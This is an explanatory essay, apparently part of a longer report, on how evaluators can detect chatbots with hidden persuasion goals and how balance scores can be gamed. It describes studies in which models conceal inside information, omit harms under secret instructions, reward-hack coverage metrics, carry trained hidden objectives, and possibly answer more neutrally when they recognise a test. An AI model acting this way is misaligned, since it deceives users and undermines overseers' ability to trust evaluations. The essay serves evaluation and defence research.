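Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the views of 1,422 of the 3,160 participants on universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone), but at most once per conversation and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot for the next eight weeks.

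The researchers used a classifier to count the conversations in which the assistant argued the assigned side, but they didn't score the answers for balance. The classifier found about 1.2 such conversations per person with the instruction and 0.01 without it. The goal was obvious in the pooled transcripts, but mainly because the assistant kept bringing up basic income. An evaluator with a fixed list of political questions would have found the goal only if the list included basic income.

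Reading conversations at random would have been a slow way to find mentions of basic income. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, so a reader would need about 87 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one mention. When the researchers tried the final instruction on 100 real opening messages, the assistant raised the subject 23% to 30% of the time, depending on the side. At that rate, a dozen conversations would give the same chance.

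The two assistants' instructions differed only in which side to favour, but the assistants argued in different ways. Passages in favour of basic income often argued for it without discussing drawbacks, while passages against it often acknowledged its benefits before expressing doubt. A balance score would probably have rated the passages in favour as more lopsided, although the two assistants had equivalent goals. An evaluator who tests a score on a planted goal should therefore also test it on the opposite goal.

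The direction of the argument also depended on the user, because the assistant contradicted each one. With one test account on each side of the issue, the two tilts would tend to cancel out, leaving a fixed lean near zero, and the sycophancy measure, (T₊ − T₋)/2, would be negative. An evaluator looking only for flattery might have mistaken this for healthy independence.

The hidden campaign moved users' attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Participants with the instructed assistant rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group did. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could do better by checking whether a chatbot starts giving more political answers to the same prompts. This seems more promising than a single balance score because it compares the model's answers with its own earlier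 ones.

### An instruction to leave things out

Before the main study, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot that is even closer to the planted-goal test. They gave half of 4,423 participants an assistant with a secret instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. The other half got an assistant instructed to cover benefits and harms about equally. They also told the one-sided assistant to look for sources that supported the benefits and instructed it, "Do not volunteer harms, risks, or 'on the other hand' caveats."

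Participants were paid to discuss social media, so the topic came up far more often than basic income later did. Those with the one-sided assistant moved 0.17 standard deviations towards its position. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable after about nine weeks. One of the most persistent effects was on what people thought scientists believed. Eight weeks after the first survey, the one-sided group's agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower.

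The published study includes both instructions in full, so anyone could run them on the same questions and check whether a balance score distinguishes the answers. It would be surprising if it didn't, because the instruction requires exactly the omissions the score counts. The basic income instruction would be a harder and more informative test, since it requires the case for one side but doesn't require leaving out the other.

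### Biased writing assistants and hidden advertising

A writing assistant's goal can be hard to notice because people see its suggestions as help with their own text. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a later survey.

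Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to other issues in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In two experiments with 2,582 people, an assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions, and participants' attitudes moved towards its position. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on both studies, called it "the subtlest of manipulations". The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

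These experiments measured people's opinions, not which arguments the suggestions left out. Balance would be hard to score in a single suggestion because a few words are too short to cover both sides. An evaluator could collect a few hundred suggestions for the same unfinished sentences and measure how strongly they favour one side overall. Half of the sentences should begin an argument for one side and half for the other. An assistant without a goal to persuade should help both kinds of writer finish their sentences, while a biased one may keep steering one kind towards the opposite conclusion.

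Undisclosed advertising works similarly, except that the missing material is often a rival product. Brian Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that inserted product advertisements into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained them. User satisfaction is therefore a poor check on this kind of partiality.

For product advice, the reference set should list the main competing products and the benefits and drawbacks of each. The developer can test for a hidden sponsor by changing who is paying. If an assistant mentions phone A's short battery life only when phone B's maker is the sponsor, the sponsorship explains why it otherwise omits this drawback. Outsiders can't change the sponsor, but they can ask the same questions before and after a company announces an advertising deal.

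### What openly persuasive models write

In the largest persuasion studies, people could easily guess the chatbot's hidden goal because they spent a whole conversation with it on one policy while it argued for one side. These studies are more useful as evidence about the content of persuasive text.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared several persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Each of 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

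The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the facts-and-evidence instruction, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate under that instruction, against 78% under the others. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, however, because a model instructed to fabricate information was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction.

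*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found the same relationship when comparing newer models with people. The models were more persuasive than elite debaters, even after the debaters had practised against the model that beat them. When the researchers made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and the advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. People were also bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

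So persuasive models relied mainly on making many claims. Neither study reports whether they also left out opposing arguments. A model instructed to argue one side presumably omits many of those arguments, but it might also raise some to rebut them, which can be more persuasive than ignoring them.

The choice of score matters here because coverage ignores how many claims an answer makes for the same point. Suppose an answer about nuclear power asserts 12 separate claims in favour, all about its safety record, and two against, one about cost and one about waste. The safety claims all express one key point, so the answer covers one point in favour and two against. Its coverage tilt is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33, which is a tilt against nuclear power. Counting claims instead gives (12 − 2)/14 = 0.71 in favour. An evaluator looking for persuasion should therefore also report the number of claims on each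 side, or at least the share of words.

The instruction given to a model also affects what kind of persuasion a balance score can detect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models to persuade, either with no further guidance or with advice to use information. Scoring texts from both conditions would show whether the measure detects persuasion in general or only persuasion that relies on information.

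### Why it matters that the goal is hidden

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) varied how much people knew about a chatbot's goal while keeping the chatbot the same. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot instructed to campaign for a policy using facts and to conceal that it was trying to persuade them. Without any label, the chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent notice that it was an AI made no meaningful difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew that it was. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

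General warnings may help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that chatbots may emphasise one side of an issue, in a study of 3,208 people. If people resist persuasion once they know about it, finding a hidden goal is worthwhile even when the text contains nothing false.

Every participant in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study talked with the same persuasive chatbot, so the transcripts can't show how a chatbot without the goal would have treated the same policy. Most of the persuasion studies have this gap:

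| Study | How the goal was hidden | Comparison without the goal | What scoring balance would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, basic income | Secret instruction, raised in passing | Unmodified assistant | Rerunning the published instructions |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | Secret instruction on a set topic | Assistant told to be balanced | Rerunning the published instructions |
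| Jakesch and colleagues | Undisclosed lean in writing suggestions | Assistant with the opposite lean | Collecting the suggestions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Thinly, in a one-sided conversation | None on the same issue | New answers from a model without the goal |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Thinly, in a one-sided conversation | None on the same issue | New answers from a model without the goal |
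| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Users knew that a campaign was involved | None | New answers from a model without the goal |

A lopsided score is a reasonable clue that a model has a hidden goal to persuade, but it doesn't prove it. Treating the sides unequally would obviously serve such a goal, and the released instructions would make it easy to measure how often a model with that goal does so. Nobody has shown, though, that its answers look different from those of a model that favors one side without such a goal.

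### Deceiving without saying anything false

Deceiving by omission means withholding a fact so that someone forms or keeps a false belief. A misleading truth, which psychologists call paltering, is an accurate statement chosen for the same purpose. Suppose a buyer asks whether a car has engine trouble, and the seller knows it leaks oil. The seller is deceiving by omission if they talk only about the gearbox, and paltering if they reply, "It passed its inspection in March."

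Both definitions depend on what the speaker knows and wants. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deceit as output that misrepresents what a system knows, with intent to mislead someone and to achieve an objective. A balance score can help with only the first part. It may show that the output omits the oil leak, but not whether the model knew about the leak or wanted the buyer to think the engine was sound.

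Classifying misleading statements also doesn't show whether a model aims to mislead. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues sorted misleading language in model output into paltering (using true statements to mislead), empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. They found that such language became more common after models were trained on people's ratings. A model could learn to use it because people rate pleasant answers highly, without any aim to mislead them.

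### The adviser and the car seller

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) avoided some of these problems by building settings in which the truth is known. In one, a financial adviser earns commission and recommends one of several products to an investor each month. One product always has the lowest expected return, the highest volatility and the highest commission. In one example it pays the adviser $3,500, while the alternatives pay $120 and nothing. The investor can't see the commissions or the expected returns, and Merrill and Srivastava count recommending that product as deceptive.

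In another setting, a used-car seller has a private list of defects. When the buyer asks about one, the seller chooses whether to disclose or conceal it and writes a reply. Choosing to conceal counts as deceptive.

Merrill and Srivastava emphasise that they never told the models to deceive. But they instructed the adviser to maximise commissions and gave the seller only two options, one of which was "conceal". The labels are also based on the chosen action, not the wording of the reply, so a seller could choose to disclose an oil leak, describe it as "a little seepage", and still be labelled honest. The adviser's label has a different weakness, since a small model might recommend the bad product by mistake.

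Even so, the car setting would be an unusually good place to test a score for omissions. The list of defects is complete and indisputable, and the researchers kept matched pairs of honest and deceptive responses that began from the same situation. If the deceptive responses scored lower, that would show that the score detects concealment, but not that it detects a goal, because the seller wants to close the sale in both responses.

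In a related test, Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to predict the point at which a model's written reasoning commits it to deception, then tried them on a setting that wasn't in the training data. Classifiers that used only the words had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.54, about the same as guessing. Those that combined two kinds of internal signal from the model reached 0.70 to 0.76. The classifiers read the models' reasoning, not their final messages, so omissions in the messages might be more revealing. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that signs of deception learned from car sales will work on investment advice.

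### Where the strategy comes from

Shkolnikov replicated a well-known experiment in which an AI stock trader called Alpha acts on an insider tip and then has to report to its manager, Amy. The test was how strongly two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, preferred to deny having had inside information. Shkolnikov compared three sets of instructions:

- a role only, as a trading system managing a portfolio;
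- the role plus a goal and a motive, since admitting the tip would forfeit the gains;
- all of that plus a tactic, which was to credit public analysis and not mention the real source.

Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with supplying only the goal and motive. When the models reasoned first and Shkolnikov measured their preference before they committed to an answer, the gap was still 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. An evaluator who finds a suspicious omission should therefore check whether the system prompt supplied the tactic before attributing it to the model, although models may be able to devise one themselves.

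An evaluator also cannot easily infer a goal from concealment. Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealing the tip would lose the gains. This exploratory result suggests that a persona can make a model more secretive without making it pursue the persona's goal, though the models may not have fully registered the payoffs.

Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 points higher, and Qwen's 13 points higher, when Amy didn't know about the tip than when she did. The differences depended heavily on the wording of the question. With one wording they were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, and with the other only 8 and 1.

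An evaluator could adapt this comparison to omissions. Suppose one investor tells an adviser "I've read the full prospectus" and another says "I haven't read the prospectus". An honest adviser has more reason to mention the fees to the second investor, while a deceptive one has more reason to hide them from that investor, because the first would notice the omission. A model that omits the fees out of habit should treat both investors alike. The prompts shouldn't mention fees, since that alone might lead the model to discuss them.

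Each version needs many repeats because random sampling can produce a false answer even when the model prefers the true one. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, this happened about one time in five in the cases where the settings allowed a false answer.

A balance score is weaker evidence of deception than of persuasion. A description of a car that lists four good points and four trivial flaws is balanced by count, but it is deceptive if it hides an oil leak. It is better to check whether the answer includes the specific facts that would change the user's decision, and to test whether the model hides them more when doing so would successfully mislead the user.

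### Audits of models with a planted objective

The experiments so far mostly put the goal in the model's instructions. Researchers can also train it into the model, where reading the prompt won't reveal it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the systems that rate models' answers. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. Three teams found the objective, using the training data, the model's internal workings and prompts designed to expose it. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

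One team's failure is weak evidence that outputs are never enough, and AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, suggests that they can be. The behaviours include opposing AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and the models don't admit to them when asked. Shkolnikov notes that AuditBench's creators deliberately trained these behaviours into the models, so the collection can't show whether models develop them on their own. It is still useful for testing detectors. An automated investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model, especially ones that generated many varied prompts.

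Investigators can therefore find a planted objective from output patterns alone, at least when they keep following up on odd answers. This method differs from asking every model the same 100 questions and calculating how far its answers lean to one side, and neither audit reports using a balance score.

AuditBench would make the missing test fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask the models trained to oppose AI regulation and the original model the same neutral questions about regulation, then compare how one-sided the answers are. They should include questions on unrelated policies, to check that the training hadn't made the models more one-sided about everything. They should also test the models trained to have other hidden behaviours, which ought to be about as balanced on regulation as the original model. Even if the test worked, the result would apply only to goals that show up under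 ordinary questioning. It could miss "sleeper agents", which researchers have trained to behave badly only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

### Products, medicine and research

Most of this research uses political questions, where people disagree about which points matter and how much. A hidden goal may be easier to test for in answers about other subjects, such as products, because an answer can be checked against the product's price and known faults.

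The same one-sided text can be ordinary advocacy from a fundraiser but hidden partiality from a general assistant. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who talked with professional fundraisers. The model had instructions to describe what donations achieve. People don't expect a fundraiser to list rival charities, but someone who asks a general assistant where to give £100 has a right to expect alternatives.

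For medical choices, the evaluator can draw the reference set from guidelines and patient leaflets, and should include the option of doing nothing. The items should not be weighted equally, because omitting a risk of stroke is much worse than omitting a risk of dry mouth. LLM judges missed most omissions in clinical notes, so a clinician should check for serious risks by hand. To test for a hidden goal, the evaluator can present the same treatment as the product of different companies, or as the cheaper or more expensive option for an insurer that runs the chatbot. It is much more suspicious if the chatbot omits risks only when the treatment suits its owner than if it omits them every time.

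Tilt is easiest to calculate for research reviews, because a careful search can produce a nearly complete list of the relevant studies. Suppose there are 20 trials of a drug, of which 12 found a benefit and 8 found none. A model's review cites 9 of the favourable trials and 2 of the others, so its coverage is 75% and 25% respectively. The raw tilt is (9 − 2)/11 = 0.64 and the baseline is (12 − 8)/20 = 0.20. Subtracting the baseline gives a corrected tilt of 0.44 towards the drug.

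If the model had picked 11 of the 20 trials at random, it would have cited two or fewer of the unfavourable ones about 4% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the model may have left out the unfavourable trials because they are smaller, older or harder to find online. The evaluator can give the model all 20 papers and ask for two new reviews, one for a neutral reader and one for the drug's manufacturer. If the unfavourable trials appear in the first review but not the second, the omissions depend on whom the review is for.

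## How a balance score can be gamed

A model that favors one side can still get a balanced score. It may include objections because they make its case more persuasive. Its developer may have trained it on the score. Or it may have picked up habits that graders reward, such as adding caveats, without treating the two sides any more fairly.

### Why persuaders mention objections

Researchers who study persuasion call a message one-sided if it ignores the opposing arguments and two-sided if it discusses them. In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe pooled the experiments that compared the two. He separated the two-sided messages that tried to refute the objections from those that only mentioned them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the results as correlations, where a positive number means that the two-sided message was more persuasive:

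| Two-sided message | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raises objections and refutes them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Raises objections without refuting them | 65 | −0.05 |

The effects are small. If half of all readers were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean about 54% were persuaded by the refuting message and 46% by the one-sided one. The effects also vary a lot between messages, so refuting an objection sometimes makes a message less persuasive. Messages that refute objections still need to be distinguished from those that leave them unanswered, because the two effects almost exactly cancel when combined, with (42 × 0.08 − 65 × 0.05)/107 coming to about 0.001. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990), an earlier experiment with 17 messages, found the same order, with refuting messages the most persuasive, one-sided ones next, and those that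 left objections unanswered last.

A skilled persuader may score as balanced by raising objections and then rebutting them. Suppose the reference set for nuclear power has five key points on each side. One answer asserts all five points in favour and mentions no objections. Another asserts the same five and raises four objections, each followed by a rebuttal. If every mention counts, the first answer has a tilt of 1 and the second has a tilt of (5 − 4)/(5 + 4), or 0.11. The second looks much fairer, although it is probably more persuasive. If only asserted points count, both answers have a tilt of 1.

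However, rebuttals are not evidence of bad faith, because an honest advocate and a model with a hidden goal could write the same ones. As *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* points out, theories of good argument require people to defend their claims against objections.

Counting only asserted points makes the score harder to game. To lower the tilt, a persuader would have to leave some objections unanswered, which on average persuades less than not mentioning them. But the persuader can avoid this by accepting an objection and arguing that something else outweighs it. O'Keefe's averages don't show how persuasive this is, which is another reason to tally outweighed objections separately.

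A persuader may also do better with serious objections than with weak ones. The British Psychological Society's *People on opposite sides* describes an experiment in which two-sided messages with only weak counterarguments, such as the claim that guns make upsetting loud noises, influenced people no more than one-sided messages did. If this holds generally, an answer full of weak objections is more likely to come from a model that has learned to satisfy a grader than from one that is good at persuasion.

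### Training a model on coverage

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* is a good example of what happens when researchers train on a measure of this kind. They trained small open models to respond to descriptions of social situations with a list of perspectives and then a summary. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward was roughly

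R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

Coverage here depends only on the model's list of perspectives, and uniqueness is the share of that list left after merging near-duplicates. Format is worth up to 0.2, for following a template. (The first two terms actually rise in steps.)

The researchers then tested the models on new situations from the same dataset, using a separate model to estimate how well each answer expressed the reference perspectives. They also used an adapted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They instructed only the untrained models to give several perspectives.

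| Model | Own test, untrained | Own test, trained | Outside test, untrained | Outside test, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

Training improved every model on both tests, so the models learned something general. But all four trained models beat the much larger GPT-5.4 on the researchers' own test and scored below it on the outside one, so anyone who saw only the first result would have overestimated them. The difference between the two results isn't necessarily due to gaming, since models usually do best on material like their training data, and the outside test's automated scores are too rough for close comparisons.

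The researchers also found a clear case of gaming when they removed the uniqueness term. The answers of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept getting longer after about 20 training steps. The researchers call this *reward hacking* because the model was raising its coverage by padding its answers rather than by finding new perspectives. With the term in place, the length settled down and the share of distinct perspectives rose from about 91% to 98%, without reducing coverage. But when the researchers made the weight on uniqueness much heavier, equal to that on coverage, the model's score on situations with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

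The matching step could also be gamed. At first, several listed perspectives could match the same reference perspective, often because they repeated words from the prompt. The researchers masked those words and allowed each reference perspective to match only once. Training without this stricter matching gave a score of 39.4 instead of 54.6.

These checks catch repetition but not irrelevance, because the reward has no term for validity. Suppose an answer lists six of eight reference perspectives on nuclear power, all distinct. Its reward is 1.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.625. If the model adds a paraphrase of each, uniqueness falls to 0.5 and a penalty for near-duplicates cancels the format reward, so the total drops to 1.275. If it instead adds six trivial perspectives that are all different, the reward stays at 1.625. Wu and Bodhwani warn that generating many different answers doesn't guarantee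 that they cover views people really hold.

The score also ignores which side a perspective supports, so six arguments for nuclear power could score as high as three for and three against. It is based on the list of perspectives, except for up to 0.05 for reusing their names in the summary, so a model could list both sides fairly and then write a summary that favours one. The researchers found that the summaries' coverage improved during training, but coverage alone wouldn't show whether a summary favours one side.

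### Companies that train for what they test

Anthropic has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024 and measures this with its own test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the same post, Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", which are almost the same qualities that the grader in its test scores.

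Anthropic trains its models to be even-handed, so a score on its own test is weaker evidence than the same score on an outsider's test would be. A company that wants an even-handed model should train for it, and Anthropic doesn't say that it trains on the test's own prompts. But the prompts have been public since November 2025, so any developer could train on them, even by accident.

A model can meet some training goals by either removing a lean or hiding it. One of the character traits Anthropic has used describes answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A model could do this by choosing neutral words while leaving out one side's best argument. Other traits Anthropic has used describe being fair and explaining different perspectives, which would be harder to fake.

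An outside measurement suggests that the training has reduced the lean but not removed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on Anthropic's test, yet in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study it still tilted libertarian and left in its coverage, priorities and use of space. Its tilts were the smallest or second smallest of the eight models on all these measures. The two tests used different prompts, and Anthropic's included a system prompt requesting even-handedness, so a difference between the results doesn't prove gaming.

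Companies have strong reasons to want a good score. President Trump's order on federal purchases made neutrality a condition of some sales, and Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) says that OpenAI relied on its own testing when it reported that GPT-5 showed less political bias than its earlier models.

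A model might learn to look balanced without being balanced, even if nobody trains it on a balance score. Developers train models on ratings from people and from other models, and both can mistake a cautious tone for fairness. When GPT-5 graded answers for Anthropic, it was lenient towards neutral-sounding ones, which shows that some raters would reward the appearance of balance. It doesn't prove that any model has learned this from its raters.

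### Forms of empty balance

| Form | Example | Scores it fools | Scores it doesn't fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token concession | "Some people worry about the cost", among five detailed points in favour | Yes-or-no score; checks for any opposing view | Coverage of each side; share of words |
| Rebutted objections | "Critics point to the price, but prices are falling" | Yes-or-no score; coverage that includes dismissed points | Coverage of asserted points; assertion asymmetry |
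| Weak version of the other side | The case on cost rests on one project from the 1970s | Yes-or-no score; coverage; share of words | Strength judging; ratings by people who hold the view |
| General hedging | "This is a complex issue with many perspectives" | Readers' overall impressions; checks for caveats | Coverage; share of words |
| Hedging one side | "Reactors are clean. Some argue that they might be costly." | Coverage; share of words | Separate ratings of how much each side is hedged |
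| Many minor points | Objections about construction traffic and the view, but not cost or waste | Number of arguments or statements | Coverage of a carefully chosen list; validity |
| Last word to one side | Objections first, then the case in favour and a verdict | Coverage; share of words; side of the first argument | A record of the last argument and the verdict |

Giving every objection a token concession can also game a coverage score. Suppose a 200-word answer asserts all five points in favour in 130 words and all five against in 30, with a short clause for each. Its coverage tilt is 0, but its tilt in space is (130 − 30)/(130 + 30), or about 0.63. A developer who trained a model only on coverage could easily end up with answers like this.

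Hedging needs two rows because counting words catches general remarks about complexity but misses hedges attached to only one side. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan treat sentences that only signal balance as structure rather than argument, and they leave words such as "might" and "some argue" out of each point's share. A general remark about complexity therefore can't improve the tilt, but a confident claim and a doubtful one can count equally. If a model consistently attaches "some argue" to one side, neither coverage nor space will show it. Anthropic's check for opposing perspectives looks for caveats and for words such as "however" and "although", which a model can add without giving the other side's arguments.

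The order of arguments can even reverse the result. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's measure of position uses only the first argument, so an answer that opens with objections to nuclear power and ends with the case for it counts as leaning against nuclear power. But the last argument may matter more to the reader. In one experiment with AI debaters, the debater that spoke second had an advantage. Also recording the last argument would take little extra work.

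To beat all of these scores at once, a model's answers would have to give the two sides similar coverage and space, argue them equally well, hedge them equally and not always end on the same side. Such answers would mostly be balanced, so the greater danger is a model that gives them only to the questions evaluators ask.

### Whether models behave differently in a test

A model that recognises a balance test might answer more carefully than it does with users. The tests are often easy to recognise. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's prompts combine a question such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" with fixed instructions on length, reading level and format, which few users would write.

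The main balance tests provide no direct evidence on whether models answer more neutrally when they recognize a test. Anthropic doesn't report checking whether the models knew they were being tested in its account of the paired prompts, and neither do Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan in their work. A high score therefore doesn't rule out this effect or provide evidence for it.

One way to find out is to run each question many times on a model that writes out its reasoning, then compare the runs in which it mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. Comparing runs of the same question matters because the questions that look most like tests may also be the ones on which the model leans most or least. However, a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

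An evaluator can also begin half of the runs with "This question is part of a test of political bias" and the other half with "I have to vote on this tomorrow". If the tilt is smaller in the runs that mention a test, the model can be more balanced than it usually is for a voter, and the test score could overstate the balance users get. This wouldn't prove that the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, since the sentence about the test may work as an instruction to be neutral.

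### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to use topics and reference sets that the developer hasn't seen. Suppose a model passes 97% of 1,350 published pairs but only 90% of 200 new ones. If the pairs are independent, the margin of error for the seven-point gap is a little over four points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new pairs might be harder, so the evaluator should also give both sets to several other models. If their scores drop by one point and this model's drops by seven, this model has probably overfitted to the published pairs.

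Adding new topics to a test takes a lot of work, because each one needs a reference set that people on both sides have checked. Keeping the test secret also prevents outsiders from checking it for slanted questions. The evaluator can solve that problem by publishing each test after using it, but then has to write another, and scores from different tests aren't directly comparable. Repeating a few old questions in every round makes it easier to tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

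Developers who train on a measure also need to check for the opposite failure. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, where they trained models to give less flattering personal advice. The model simulated the other people a user's actions would affect, predicted whether each would accept a given answer, and was trained to favor answers acceptable to all of them. On forum posts whose top-rated reply blamed the user, this cut how often the model sided with the user from 75.0% to 34.1%. A model that blamed everyone would have scored even better, so the researchers also counted how often the model blamed users whom the top reply had cleared.

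They also noticed that some trained models began to answer as if they were one of the people affected, describing their own hurt feelings, and needed further training to stop. Neither figure would have revealed this. Training for coverage may also lead to false balance, so a developer who does it should test the model on settled questions. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because a score is unlikely to detect every odd habit.

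Comparing each side's case with other cases for the same side shows when a model has given a weak version of the opposing view, but this takes so much work that it may only be practical for a few dozen topics. A developer could also train a model on an LLM judge's preferences, and the model might then learn the style that judge scores highly. Using human judges, or LLM judges from companies whose models the developer didn't use in training, reduces this risk but costs more.

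Counting only the points a response asserts, and leaving out those it dismisses, takes much less work because the judge has to label the dismissed points anyway. But dismissals are hard to label, and this count penalises a model for rebutting a false objection, so it is best used only for contested questions.

Ordinary tasks, such as drafting a letter to a local councillor, are harder for a model to recognise as tests. They also cover situations that Anthropic's original test leaves out. That test scores only one response to one short prompt, but a model could answer the first question fairly and start to favour one side later in the conversation. Ordinary tasks are difficult to score, however. A long conversation may also contain only one or two arguments about the policy in question, so the evaluator will need many more responses for the same margin of error.
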